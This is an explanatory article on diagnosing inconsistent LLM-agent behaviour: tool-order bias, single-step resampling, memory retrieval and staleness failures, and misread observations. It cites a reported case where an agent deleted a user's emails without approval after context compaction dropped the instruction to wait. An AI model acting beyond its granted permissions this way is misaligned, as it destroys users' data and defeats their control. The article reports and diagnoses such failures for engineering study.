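Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, studied how models choose between tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. The model sees each tool's name, its server's name, a description and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. The team gave five recent models 50 requests for each of five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order. For each request, the model chose between two, three or five tools that could all do the job and differed in only one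 of those four pieces of information. The team rotated the order of the tools to separate the effect of position from the effect of wording.

When two order-placing tools differed only in the tool's or server's name, all five models chose whichever came first in 92% to 100% of trials. The names of a tool's inputs also affected the choice. When an email tool's "to" field was renamed "recipient_id", the share of trials in which models chose that tool dropped to between 1% and 10%, compared with 35% to 51% when the field was renamed "receiver". Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" implies a code number, which the requests did not contain. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same description of the field, which supports this explanation.

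To compare these effects, the team fitted a model of the same form as softmax:

$$\Pr(\text{tool } i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i + \gamma_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j + \gamma_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the tool has the more common version of the feature being varied and 0 if it has the other, $\beta$ is the effect of the common version, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. For tools in the same position, the common version multiplies the odds of selection by $e^{\beta}$. One task required the name of a code repository and its owner. GPT-5.4 mini preferred a tool with separate fields for the two over a tool with one combined field, with a $\beta$ of 3.82, or odds of about 46 to 1. When the request gave the two as a single path, such as "cedar-labs/web-dashboard", $\beta$ fell to 1.95, or about 7 to 1. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the preference reversed. The format of the data in a request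 can therefore change which tool a model chooses, even when the information is the same.

A real difference between the tools usually mattered more than their order. When a request asked to copy someone in and only one tool had a "cc" field, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second. But if the same tool also used "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise chose a tool that could not copy anyone in. Each trial tested a single choice, with extended reasoning off or at its minimum, and no tool was run. An agent that can reason at length or recover from an error might do better.

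*Advertising to Agents* (2026) also found strong order effects. With identical listings, two small OpenAI models chose the first tool 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an exploratory test with five tools, three models picked the one with a sales-style description in every trial, wherever it appeared, and Claude picked it in 47% of trials, compared with 20% expected by chance. One of the two OpenAI models, however, strongly favoured the second position when the praised tool had a limit too low for the request. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) had already reported a preference for the first tool in GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B.

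Whether such a bias makes an agent inconsistent depends on the scaffold. If the scaffold always lists the tools in the same order, the agent will keep making the same choice. If it builds a new list each time, for example by searching a large catalogue, the order may change, and the choice with it, even at a temperature of zero. An arbitrary choice between two tools is not irrational if they are equally good, but it is a problem if one is slower, costs more or lacks something the task needs.

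### Changes outside the agent

Sometimes an agent behaves differently because it has received different information. A web page may show a new price. In tests of customer-service agents, another language model often plays the customer, and it may phrase a complaint differently each time. A provider may also update a hosted model without changing the name operators use for it. This change is hard to classify because the model is part of the agent, but to the operator it looks like a change in the environment.

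Fixing the random seed, the starting value for the pseudo-random draws, does not help with any of these. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording or freezing whatever the agent receives, including tool outputs, retrieved notes and the list of available tools.

### Resampling a single step

An operator can separate these causes by repeating one step instead of the whole run. The operator sends the exact context from that step to the model many times with the same settings, and records the action chosen each time without carrying it out. The observations are fixed, so any remaining variation comes from sampling or numerical effects. To tell those two apart, the operator can repeat the test at temperature zero, and then with batch-invariant kernels if the model runs on the operator's own hardware.

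Suppose that the shop's agent placed its duplicate order in some runs and not in others. The operator takes Thursday's context from a run that went wrong and resamples that step 100 times:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About half the samples reorder | The two actions were nearly tied, and chance decided between them |
| All the samples reorder | This context reliably leads to the duplicate, so the runs that went well probably had a different context |
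| No samples reorder | The original order was a rare draw, or the model or its settings have changed since |

If the model reorders in every sample, the operator should next change one part of the context at a time, such as the sequence of the tools or the wording of the supplier's email, and resample after each change. The operator should also let the model rewrite its reasoning in each sample, because resampling only the tool call could hide a tie that occurred earlier in the text.

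A small number of samples can miss variation in an agent's actions. If two actions have probabilities of 52.5% and 47.5%, five samples will all show the same action about 6% of the time. An action with a 5% chance will not appear in 20 samples more than a third of the time, and it takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a coding agent that had to find the files responsible for a software bug. The researchers cut recorded runs off at chosen points, reset the code to its original state and let the agent continue. To check that the environment was not adding variation, they repeated 100 tool actions three times each and got identical results. They replayed each point four to six times, and at about half of the points the agent took at least two different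 next actions. Actions counted as different if they used different tools or targets. With so few replays, they probably missed some rarer actions.

A different next action often did not change the result. In a related test, He and colleagues ran eight continuations to the end from each of 190 points, and at about half of those points all eight found the same proportion of the correct files. The variation in results depended mainly on the task and very little on how far into the run the agent was.

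### Why was the wrong action a close option?

Sampling and rounding can explain why an agent reordered on one occasion and waited on another, but not why the model gave the two actions nearly equal logits. In the shop example, the duplicate order had a much higher expected loss than waiting, so giving them nearly equal logits is a mistake whichever action the software then picks.

Lowering the temperature does not correct that mistake. If "wait" is slightly ahead, the agent will nearly always choose the right action at a temperature of zero. If "order" is ahead by 0.1, as in the earlier example, the agent chooses the wrong action 52.5% of the time at a temperature of 1, and lowering the temperature to zero makes it more consistent but wrong almost every time. To find out why the duplicate order scored so well, the operator has to look for a failure of memory, observation or action choice.

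## How do memory failures change what an agent does?

A memory failure changes what is in the model's context when it chooses an action. If the note of Tuesday's order is missing on Thursday, the model would probably place a duplicate order almost every time that step was resampled. The note can be lost at several points between the two days, or it can reach the model damaged or outdated.

### From Tuesday's order to Thursday's decision

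Memory systems differ in design, but a fact usually passes through the same stages before it affects an action. The table shows these stages for the shop's agent, which is restocking crisps this week.

| Stage | A possible failure | What the agent then does |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: turning recent messages into a short note | "Order crisps only when fewer than ten boxes remain" becomes "order crisps" | Orders crisps when the shelves are full |
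| Storage: saving the note | The system never saves the note of Tuesday's order | Places the order again |
| Update or deletion: comparing a new fact with existing records | The supplier moves the delivery to Saturday, but the Friday record stays | Plans for a Friday delivery |
| Retrieval: finding records for the current step | The search returns old sales notes and misses the order | Places the order again |
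| Placement: inserting the records into the context | The scaffold inserts both delivery dates without showing which is newer | Plans for Friday in some runs and Saturday in others |
| Use: choosing an action with the records in view | The model has the order note in its context but disregards it | Contradicts its own earlier decision |

The duplicate order appears at two stages, and it could also result from a failure at the last one.

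A system updating its memory can also make the opposite mistake and treat two compatible facts as contradictory. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that knows "Dan likes pizza" and therefore rejects "Dan likes burgers". In the shop, an order for juice might overwrite an open order for crisps from the same supplier.

### Why a search can miss the right note

Most memory stores are too large to put into the context whole, so the scaffold searches them. It usually does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get lists that point in similar directions. If $q$ is the embedding of the search query and $m$ the embedding of a stored note, their cosine similarity is

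$$\cos(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}.$$

The scaffold ranks the notes by this score and passes only the top $k$ to the model, even if the next note scored almost as high.

Suppose that the shop's store holds five notes and $k$ is 3. The similarities below are invented:

| Stored note | "Have we ordered crisps for the weekend?" | "Do we need crisps for the weekend?" |
|---|---|---|
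| Ordered 20 boxes of crisps, due Friday | **0.80** | 0.69 |
| Weekend crisp sales were high last month | **0.71** | **0.78** |
| Crisps sell out on sunny weekends | **0.66** | **0.74** |
| The crisp supplier has changed its prices | 0.62 | **0.70** |
| The fridge needs a repair | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The bold notes reach the model. The first query ranks the order highest. The second query serves the same decision, but its wording is closer to notes about demand, and the order scores 0.01 too low to be retrieved. The model often writes the search query itself, so random sampling can produce one wording in one run and the other in the next. The agent would then reorder in some runs and not in others, even though its memory store was identical.

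Similarity is not the only thing a search can take into account. An influential early scheme comes from Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who simulated a small town with 25 characters run by a language model. They scored each memory as

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}}\cdot\text{relevance}.$$

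Recency was 0.995 raised to the number of simulated hours since the system last retrieved the memory. The language model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the memory was created, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance was cosine similarity. The team rescaled each part to between 0 and 1 and set all three weights to 1. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) claims that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme, whereas Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, describe plain cosine similarity as the default in most deployed systems.

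The agent might still fail to retrieve the note about the crisp order if it used the combined score. Suppose the agent wrote that note 48 hours ago and has not retrieved it since, but retrieved the three notes about sales, sunny weekends and prices 24 hours ago. The order note's recency is $0.995^{48}$, or 0.79, and theirs is $0.995^{24}$, or 0.89. The order note now scores lower on recency as well as relevance, and a routine purchase would probably get a low importance rating. Each retrieval also resets a note's recency, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve the same note again.

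The wording of stored facts seems to strongly affect whether similarity search finds the current version. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of real facts that had changed, such as a cyclist's team, and then asked for the current one. Similarity search ranked the current version first for 46% of questions when every statement used the person's or organisation's full name, but for only 11% when every statement after the first used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The oldest statement was probably the closest match because it and the question both used the full name.

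### A rule that loses its condition

Even a perfect search can't find what the agent needs if the note no longer contains it. Garg and colleagues designed tests for separate stages of memory and ran them on four open-source systems: Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. In one test, they put a rule about a fictional person into a short essay, had each system store the essay, and later asked a question that depended on the rule's condition.

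In one essay, a character called Thorne builds miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. When the system was asked whether Thorne would start a build at 5 out of 10, it retrieved one note that he builds tiny clockwork automatons and another that he keeps a motivation chart on the workshop wall. Neither note included the threshold. The model answered that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might tinker. The correct answer was no. The model's answer was a sensible guess from the notes, and no change to the search could have supplied the missing number.

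For each needed fact, a grading model checked in order whether any trace of it was in the store, whether the critical details had survived, whether the search had returned it and whether the answering model had used it. The first failed check determined which stage was blamed. When a rule was spread over three separate sentences, all four systems lost or altered conditions. Mem0 also failed to save many details from longer essays, because its internal model did not issue enough commands to record them.

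Garg and colleagues tried storing the original text instead of summaries. This removed the summary failures by design but made retrieval worse, because long unedited records mix several subjects in one embedding and nothing links related facts in different records. The unedited store did best on the tests about conditions and worst on questions that required several scattered facts.

### Missing records and unused records

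Yuan and colleagues tested whether wrong answers come mainly from the search or from how the model uses the results. They gave GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard benchmark, with five retrieved records per question. They combined three ways of storing the conversations (raw three-turn chunks, extracted facts, and one summary per session) with three ways of searching them. The search methods were embedding similarity, a keyword score called BM25, and a hybrid in which GPT-5.2 chose the best five candidates from both.

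They then applied three diagnostic tests:

- A language model judged whether each retrieved record was relevant to the question.
- GPT-5-mini answered once with the records and once without them, and the judge decided whether the records had helped, harmed or made no difference.
- The judge sorted the wrong answers. A retrieval failure meant that the system had not supplied enough information. A utilisation failure meant that at least one relevant record was present but the answer was still wrong. A hallucination meant that the answer contradicted the records.

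These are the results for raw storage, as percentages of all questions:

| Search method | Correct | Retrieval failure | Utilisation failure | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 59.2 | 35.3 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| Embedding similarity | 77.9 | 15.8 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Hybrid | 81.1 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 1.2 |

Across all nine combinations of search and storage methods, retrieval failures affected 11% to 46% of questions and utilisation failures 4% to 8%. With hybrid search and raw storage, records improved the answer to 79% of questions. Changing the search method moved average accuracy by 20 points, mostly because keyword search performed poorly. Hybrid search beat plain similarity search by less than four points. Changing the storage method moved average accuracy by about six points. The paper puts the effect of storage at 3 to 8 points, but its results show a 13-point spread under keyword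 search.

Yuan and colleagues use "retrieval failure" more broadly than *MemFail* does. They did not measure losses at writing separately, so they counted a retrieval failure even when a summary had dropped the answer before storage. As the search improved, the model's own mistakes (utilisation failures) made up a larger share of the remaining errors, rising from about an eighth with keyword search to a third with hybrid search.

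Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2ActBench*, tested memory through action instead of question answering. Each of their 400 tasks asks an agent to call a tool, but the request, such as "book that flight", leaves out details that the user gave in earlier conversations. The agent has to find those details and put them into the right arguments. The researchers sorted the errors of seven memory systems into missed retrieval, evidence retrieved but not used, invented default values, corrupted long values such as web addresses, and wrong tool choice. Missed retrieval was the largest category even for the strongest systems, though unused evidence became more common as the systems improved.

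They also supplied the correct memories directly, which ruled out search errors. The F1 score for arguments, which combines how many were right with how many were found, rose from 30.7 with the best search to 53.8. Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, but the remaining gap, from 53.8 to 100, is twice as large as the gain from perfect retrieval. Some of that gap may come from flaws in the automatically generated tasks. The rest must come from how the models, all from the older Qwen2.5 family, used the evidence they had. For example, when no one had specified a value, the models often made up a plausible one instead of using the tool's default.

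*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to follow a user's views over the evidence, when those views come from memory. In one example, an agent should not rank a laptop above one with better specifications just because the user is fond of it. With Qwen3-8B answering, 61% to 62% of the errors in three memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem) occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

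The four studies compare as follows:

| Study | What the agent must do | How errors are divided | Where most errors fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Recall facts from conversations | Detail lost at writing counts as a retrieval failure | Retrieval |
| Garg and colleagues | Recall conditions, preferences and chains of facts | The earliest failed stage gets the blame | Summarising or retrieval, depending on the test |
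| Shen and colleagues | Fill in a tool's arguments from memory | Missing evidence is separate from unused evidence | Retrieval |
| Xiang and colleagues | Decide whether a memory should affect the answer | Relevant memory present or absent | Use, in three systems |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In a recall task, the needed memory is hard to find but easy to use. Xiang and colleagues wrote their questions to be closely related to the user's old remarks, so a search finds those remarks easily and the hard part is giving them the right weight. In four earlier memory benchmarks they examined, including LoCoMo, 47% to 66% of all answers were wrong and lacked the evidence, while only 6% to 14% were wrong even though the evidence was present.

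The 61% to 62% is also an average over quite different patterns. When memory conflicted with evidence, A-Mem retrieved both in every valid case and was right 26% of the time. LightMem retrieved only the misleading memory in 89% of cases and was never right in those cases. Accuracy also varied with the model, and on questions about a changed preference, A-Mem was right 24% of the time with Qwen3-8B but 73% with the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An operator therefore can't apply a general share of memory errors from these studies to another agent. For tasks that mostly involve looking up past facts, though, a missing record is the more likely cause.

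### Old facts beside new ones

When a stored fact changes, it is hard to tell a memory failure from a failure of use. Suppose a delivery moves from Friday to Saturday, and the search returns both the old note and the new one. If the model plans for Friday, an analyst could blame the memory system for keeping the old note or the model for using it.

Similarity search can't separate the two notes, because both match a question about the delivery equally well. In Murshed's test on 468 changing facts, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 93% of the time, up from 46%. But the outdated version was still in the context, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy when answering from the top five results fell from 56% to 33%. Reversing the order of the same results raised accuracy above that of plain similarity search,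 which suggests that the model tended to use whichever version came later in the list.

Murshed isolated the effect with two versions of a memory system that returned the same first result for every question. One kept all past statements and the other overwrote a statement when a newer version arrived. Only the lower-ranked results differed:

| Answering model | Keeps old versions, no dates shown | Overwrites them, no dates shown | Keeps old versions, dates shown |
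|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.4% | 97.9% | 95.7% |

Showing the year beside each statement worked almost as well as removing the old ones. The fault was therefore in what the scaffold showed the model. It left out dates that were in the store, so the model had no sound basis for choosing between the statements. As with the shop's missing note, the model's wrong answers were reasonable given what it saw, even though they were irrational for the agent as a whole.

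A model can also choose an outdated fact when the prompt shows which version is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave models four numbered statements per question, including the latest version of the relevant fact, and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the other three statements were unrelated, Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 errors across the two models repeated the outdated fact.

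This is much better evidence of a failure of use, but the models may have preferred the old facts because they matched what the models had learned in training. The updates were invented and often contradicted common knowledge. In one case, the later statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the "outdated" one named the real author, Beaumarchais. A stock agent might do better with delivery dates, which it wouldn't have learned in training.

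*STALE* (2026) reports that models can recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to act on the change. It used 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier memory. Models also tended to accept questions that assumed the old fact was still true. If the shop's owner asks "What time on Friday are the crisps coming?", the agent may answer with a time even though its latest note gives Saturday as the delivery day.

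### The context as memory

An agent that keeps its whole history in the context doesn't have to search for a fact, but the model can still overlook it in a long input. The decline in performance as the input grows is usually called context rot. In a separate test, Poikarayil and colleagues increased the retrieved text from about four statements to about 34. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the latest version of the fact was present every time. Most of the questions also had an outdated version in the context. The longer text caused only three errors on the 26 that did not, so most of the errors it caused were on questions where the model already had to choose between versions.

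Giving an agent only selected parts of a conversation removes misleading text, but it can also remove something the agent needs. Xiang and colleagues gave a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, either the full conversation or a few pieces chosen by a simple search. When the user's memory conflicted with evidence, accuracy was 60% with the full conversation and 84% with the selected pieces. When the task was to apply a user's valid preferences, the full conversation did better, at 60% compared with 49%.

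Agents may be especially likely to miss facts in the middle of a long history. Shen and colleagues found that A-Mem's score fell from about 36% to 25% when the earliest evidence lay in the second quarter of the history. They compare this with models' known tendency to neglect the middle of a long input. The comparison is loose because A-Mem retrieves selected records, so a record from the middle of the history may not appear in the middle of the context.

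Even a very long context eventually fills up, and the scaffold then usually replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives whatever the summary omits, even if the agent keeps the full history in storage.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models that accept a million tokens and forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores on standard tasks hardly changed. In real coding sessions, however, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work, and exclusions such as "don't touch X", far more often than descriptions of what to build. On one benchmark, more rules disappeared as the number of compactions grew.

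These results are compatible. A coding agent that loses a detail about a file can open the file again, but a user's instruction may exist only in the conversation. Many benchmarks also score the finished product, so they would not detect a broken rule about how to produce it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a more serious example, in which an agent was asked to suggest emails for deletion and told "don't act until I tell you to". The agent obeyed before compaction but deleted emails without approval afterwards. To an observer, the agent seems to reverse itself for no reason, but the model that deleted the emails was working from a summary. The paper proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the task summary.

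The shop could lose an instruction in the same way. If the owner says "don't order from this supplier until I've spoken to them", a summary might mention that the shop needs crisps but leave out the instruction to wait. Because a model writes each summary, it may include the instruction in some runs but not others.

### What successful repairs reveal about the cause

Repairing only one stage helps show whether that stage was at fault. In Murshed's test of Graphiti, a system that stores facts as a network, the problem was in retrieval rather than updating. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and put the current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed made the search use the marks, this rose to 83%, and the accuracy of the answers rose from 59% to 89%.

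Short forms of names caused a different problem. Murshed reduced it by matching names in the question as well as in the stored statements. The share of questions for which the search returned the wrong fact altogether fell from 16.7% to 4.5%. The gain may be smaller in ordinary use, because every question used the full name and the matcher had a list of all the names.

Methods meant to fix how an agent updates its memory can destroy information. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a method in which a model reviews the five nearest stored facts whenever a new one arrives and keeps, rewrites or deletes each. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, 98% of answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-14B made them, the method deleted facts about people the new statement had not mentioned, and 13% of the facts tested could no longer be found in any version. *STALE* also reports better results from a system that decides whether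 old memories are still valid when it writes to memory.

Some general-purpose fixes helped little. Garg and colleagues found that retrieving more records helped when the agent needed several scattered facts, but not when a summary had already omitted the condition. Using a stronger model inside the memory system did not raise accuracy on most tests, and sometimes lowered it because the model wrote wordier notes.

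Instructions to the answering model helped in some cases and hurt in others. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full conversation in the context, this raised accuracy by 31.6 points when memory conflicted with evidence, so the model could evidently weigh the two better than it had been. But the same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering accuracy by 10 to 28 points on average.

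The shop can run a similar test on its duplicate order. The operator takes Thursday's context, inserts the correct order note by hand and resamples the step. If the agent stops reordering, the problem was that the correct note didn't reach the context, and the operator can check whether the store contained it. If the agent still reorders with an accurate, dated note in its context, the cause must be how the model reads the note or how it chooses its action.

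## How do agents misread what they observe?

A correct note in the context does not settle what the agent will do, because the agent usually checks the current situation as well. Suppose that on Thursday the shop's agent opens the supplier's website before deciding whether to order crisps. The page should show that 20 boxes are scheduled for Friday. The agent could still place a second order for any of these reasons:

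| What went wrong | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The observation is false | A fault at the supplier makes the website list the order as cancelled | Compare the page with an independent source, such as a phone call to the supplier |
| Software cuts or garbles a true observation | The page lists 60 orders, but the scaffold passes on only the first 50 | Compare the raw page with the text in the model's context |
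| The model misinterprets a complete observation | The context contains "scheduled", but the model writes that the order fell through | Give the model the page alone and ask for the order's status |
| The model understands the observation but ignores it | The model writes "20 boxes arrive on Friday" and then orders 20 more | Look for a correct statement of the fact before the action that contradicts it |

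The operator should make these checks from top to bottom, since asking whether the model misread a page is useful only if the page was correct and arrived whole. The hardest distinction is whether the model misinterpreted an observation or ignored it, because models often write nothing about what they observe, and a correct answer to a later question doesn't prove that the model had the fact right when it acted.

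### When the observation is wrong

An agent that relies on its tools could do worse when they return bad information than when they return nothing. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only what the tools returned, keeping the prompt, tools, step limit and temperature the same. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from more than one Wikipedia page, the agent received accurate search results, no results, or genuine paragraphs from pages that did not match the search. The paper ran the same comparison on FEVER, where the agent had to verify a claim. In a smaller test with maths problems, a calculator returned numbers that were about 10% off.

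The HotpotQA scores are F1, here the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one. The others are percentages correct.

| Task and model | Accurate results | No results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Maths with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

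In every case, models scored lower with wrong search results than with none. GPT-4o could answer about half of the HotpotQA questions from its own knowledge, but almost none when the search kept returning the wrong pages. A better search tool raised Qwen's score with accurate results to 54.9 but left the other two scores almost unchanged, so a weak search tool doesn't explain the pattern. Wrong pages on a related topic lowered the score nearly as much as the shuffled pages did, to 9.5.

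Misplaced trust in the tools, which is the paper's explanation, may be only part of the cause. When the tools returned wrong results, GPT-4o took an average of 7.81 steps out of a maximum of eight, so in many runs it was probably still searching when it ran out of steps. If it was looking for better evidence, it did not fully trust the results it had. An empty result may help because it prompts the agent to stop searching and answer from memory.

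Agents recovered when accurate results followed an early wrong one. When only the first search returned a wrong page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above the 22.3 it scored with no results. Zhang, Wan and colleagues also report that corrupting only the first result caused a large share of the total damage to this model's performance, which is hard to reconcile with that recovery. A single wrong result affected GPT-4o much less, and it failed only when the wrong results continued.

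Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable raised F1 by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. Qwen's runs that began with more hedging failed more often. A verifier that ran each search twice and discarded the results if they disagreed let no wrong results through when 70% of results were wrong, but Qwen gained only 5.9 points and Llama lost 4.8. The team suggests that an agent without evidence has to rely on its own knowledge, which may be poor. The verifier accepted 106 of 1,279 results (8%), close to the 9% chance that two independent searches would both be accurate (0.3 × 0.3), so it kept only about three in ten accurate results.

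### When software cuts or garbles the observation

A true observation passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the model, and any of them can damage it. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical agent whose tool returned only part of a patient's record by default. The agent often didn't know the record was incomplete and carried on as if it had the full history. With GPT-4.1, 10 of the 11 failed medical tasks failed because the agent hadn't gathered all the necessary data. When the team made the tool report how many records existed and how many it had returned, these failures disappeared. Four tasks then failed because the agent read so much more that it reached its limit on turns or tokens.

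Similar faults are common in agents that operate a graphical user interface (GUI). *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications. One application, the web agent SeeAct, was looking for a table column that it could reach only by scrolling sideways. Its tool showed the model only the visible part of the table, and the agent repeatedly concluded that the column didn't exist. In another application, a tool reported success before the screen had finished updating, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. A third could pass a web page of more than 530,000 tokens to a model with a limit of 128,000.

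Of the 335 failures, 88 (26.3%) arose while the software was observing the screen or locating a target on it. The paper's averages imply that about 39 of these were wrongly located targets, 14 were gaps in what the tools showed, and 35 involved something that did not exist, such as a file the agent claimed to have saved. These shares do not measure how often each fault occurs in use, because the team began with 99 confirmed defects and then searched the other applications for the same mistakes, which favours faults that are easy to recognise in code.

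Developers can usually fix this kind of failure with ordinary programming, without a better model. For example, a scaffold can wait for the screen to stop changing before taking a screenshot, and it can add a note to the model's input when it has shortened a page.

### A correct answer in isolation

Models also make mistakes with complete and accurate text. Song and colleagues collected 142 failed traces, containing 3,656 turns, from agents that handled airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. The agents used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini or o3. The team divided each task into small steps and labelled the first step that failed. The table of GPT-4.1's failures lists 53, of which 14 were errors in processing a tool's output. (Some percentages in the paper's text do not match these counts.)

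Most of these errors involved simple operations. A third were comparisons, such as finding all the items below a certain price, and the rest were calculations, sorting, or picking out an item such as the most expensive. In one run, the agent collected all the handling times it needed for a set of customer cases but miscalculated the average.

To test whether the model could perform the operation, the team gave it only the essential information, which for the average was the list of times. They report that the model could now "consistently" perform the operation it had failed. Models also applied the airline's booking rules correctly when given them in isolation. Song and colleagues conclude that the surrounding text had distracted the model, and they attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens.

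At each layer, attention gives every earlier token a score for its relevance to the current one. Softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities, converts these scores into weights, and the model takes a weighted sum of information from the tokens. The weights always sum to one, so irrelevant tokens take some weight from relevant ones. If one relevant token scores 5 and all the others score 0, the relevant token gets 60% of the weight among 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 1.5% among 10,000. Real models run many of these calculations in parallel and can learn to give relevant tokens much higher scores, so long inputs do not always cause errors. Text that resembles the relevant information, such as a second list of times, may do more harm than its length would suggest, because it also scores highly.

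The isolation test shows that the model could perform the operation. It is weaker evidence of distraction, because the short prompt also told the model which operation to perform and which data to use, which it had to work out for itself in the full task. Chance may also have contributed, because the team selected operations that had failed, and some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt even with the full context. The paper doesn't report any retries with the full context or the number of operations retested.

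An operator can separate these explanations by resampling the failed step several times with the full context, then again with parts of the surrounding text removed. If the shop's agent misreads the order status in most samples, but reads it correctly after the operator deletes an unrelated list of cancelled orders, distraction is the likely cause.

Song and colleagues reduced these errors by having the tools process the data for the model. For example, a product search also returned the products sorted by price. GPT-4.1's errors in processing tool output fell from five to two in the airline tasks and from five to one in the shop tasks. This repair is useful, but it can't confirm what caused the errors, because it removes the operation the model had to perform and leaves the distraction in place.

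### Information that the agent sees but does not use

Some agents ignore information that would solve the whole task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". An agent built on gpt-oss-120b saw this in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the same agent found a file called solution.sh in 81.2% of runs and opened or ran it in 37.1%.

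There is little evidence that the agent understood the information and ignored it. The team had another model, GLM-4.7, read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after it came across a solution. In 78.3% of the AppWorld runs in which the agent saw the command but did not use it, its reasoning never mentioned the command. In another 21.0%, its reasoning mentioned the command without any plan to use it, for example by listing "solution" among the available apps. The agent never said it avoided the command because it suspected a trap.

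The agent could use the information when a message drew attention to it. In Terminal-Bench, asking the agent to reflect on what it had just observed raised the share of runs that used the solution from 37.1% to 53.3%, and directly instructing it to run the file raised the share to 95.0%. More reasoning also helped, although it made almost no difference in AppWorld.

This test is unusual because an agent may have learned in training to do the work itself rather than copy a ready-made answer. The agents rarely stated such a preference in their reasoning, but they could have the habit without stating it.

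In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks to see whether the agent already had the information it needed when it took the wrong action. In ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, the action contradicted information already in the context in 20 of the failures, and the agent had never obtained the information in 8. In AppWorld, the counts were 10 and 11. An agent fails in the second way if, for example, it orders everything in a shopping cart without looking inside, when the user wanted only the items on a list.

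The samples are small, and a script or another model assigned the labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook information when it appeared many steps earlier or is in a long response full of irrelevant fields. They added a second agent to check every action that would change something, such as placing an order. This agent repeats relevant facts from earlier in the run and looks up missing ones. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. Because the second agent does both, the result does not show how much of the gain came from repeating facts the first agent had already seen.

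### How a screenshot becomes a click

An agent that works from screenshots can make more kinds of mistakes, because the model has to find things on the screen as well as interpret them. The model typically divides an image into a grid of small squares, called patches. Its vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and often merges neighbouring patches. The results enter the context as image tokens, alongside the text.

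Suppose each image token covers 28 by 28 pixels. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels then takes 69 × 39, or 2,691, tokens. A 16-by-16-pixel icon fills about a third of the area one token covers. If the scaffold halves the screenshot's width and height to save tokens, the icon fills only about a twelfth of that area and may lose the details that distinguish it from its neighbours.

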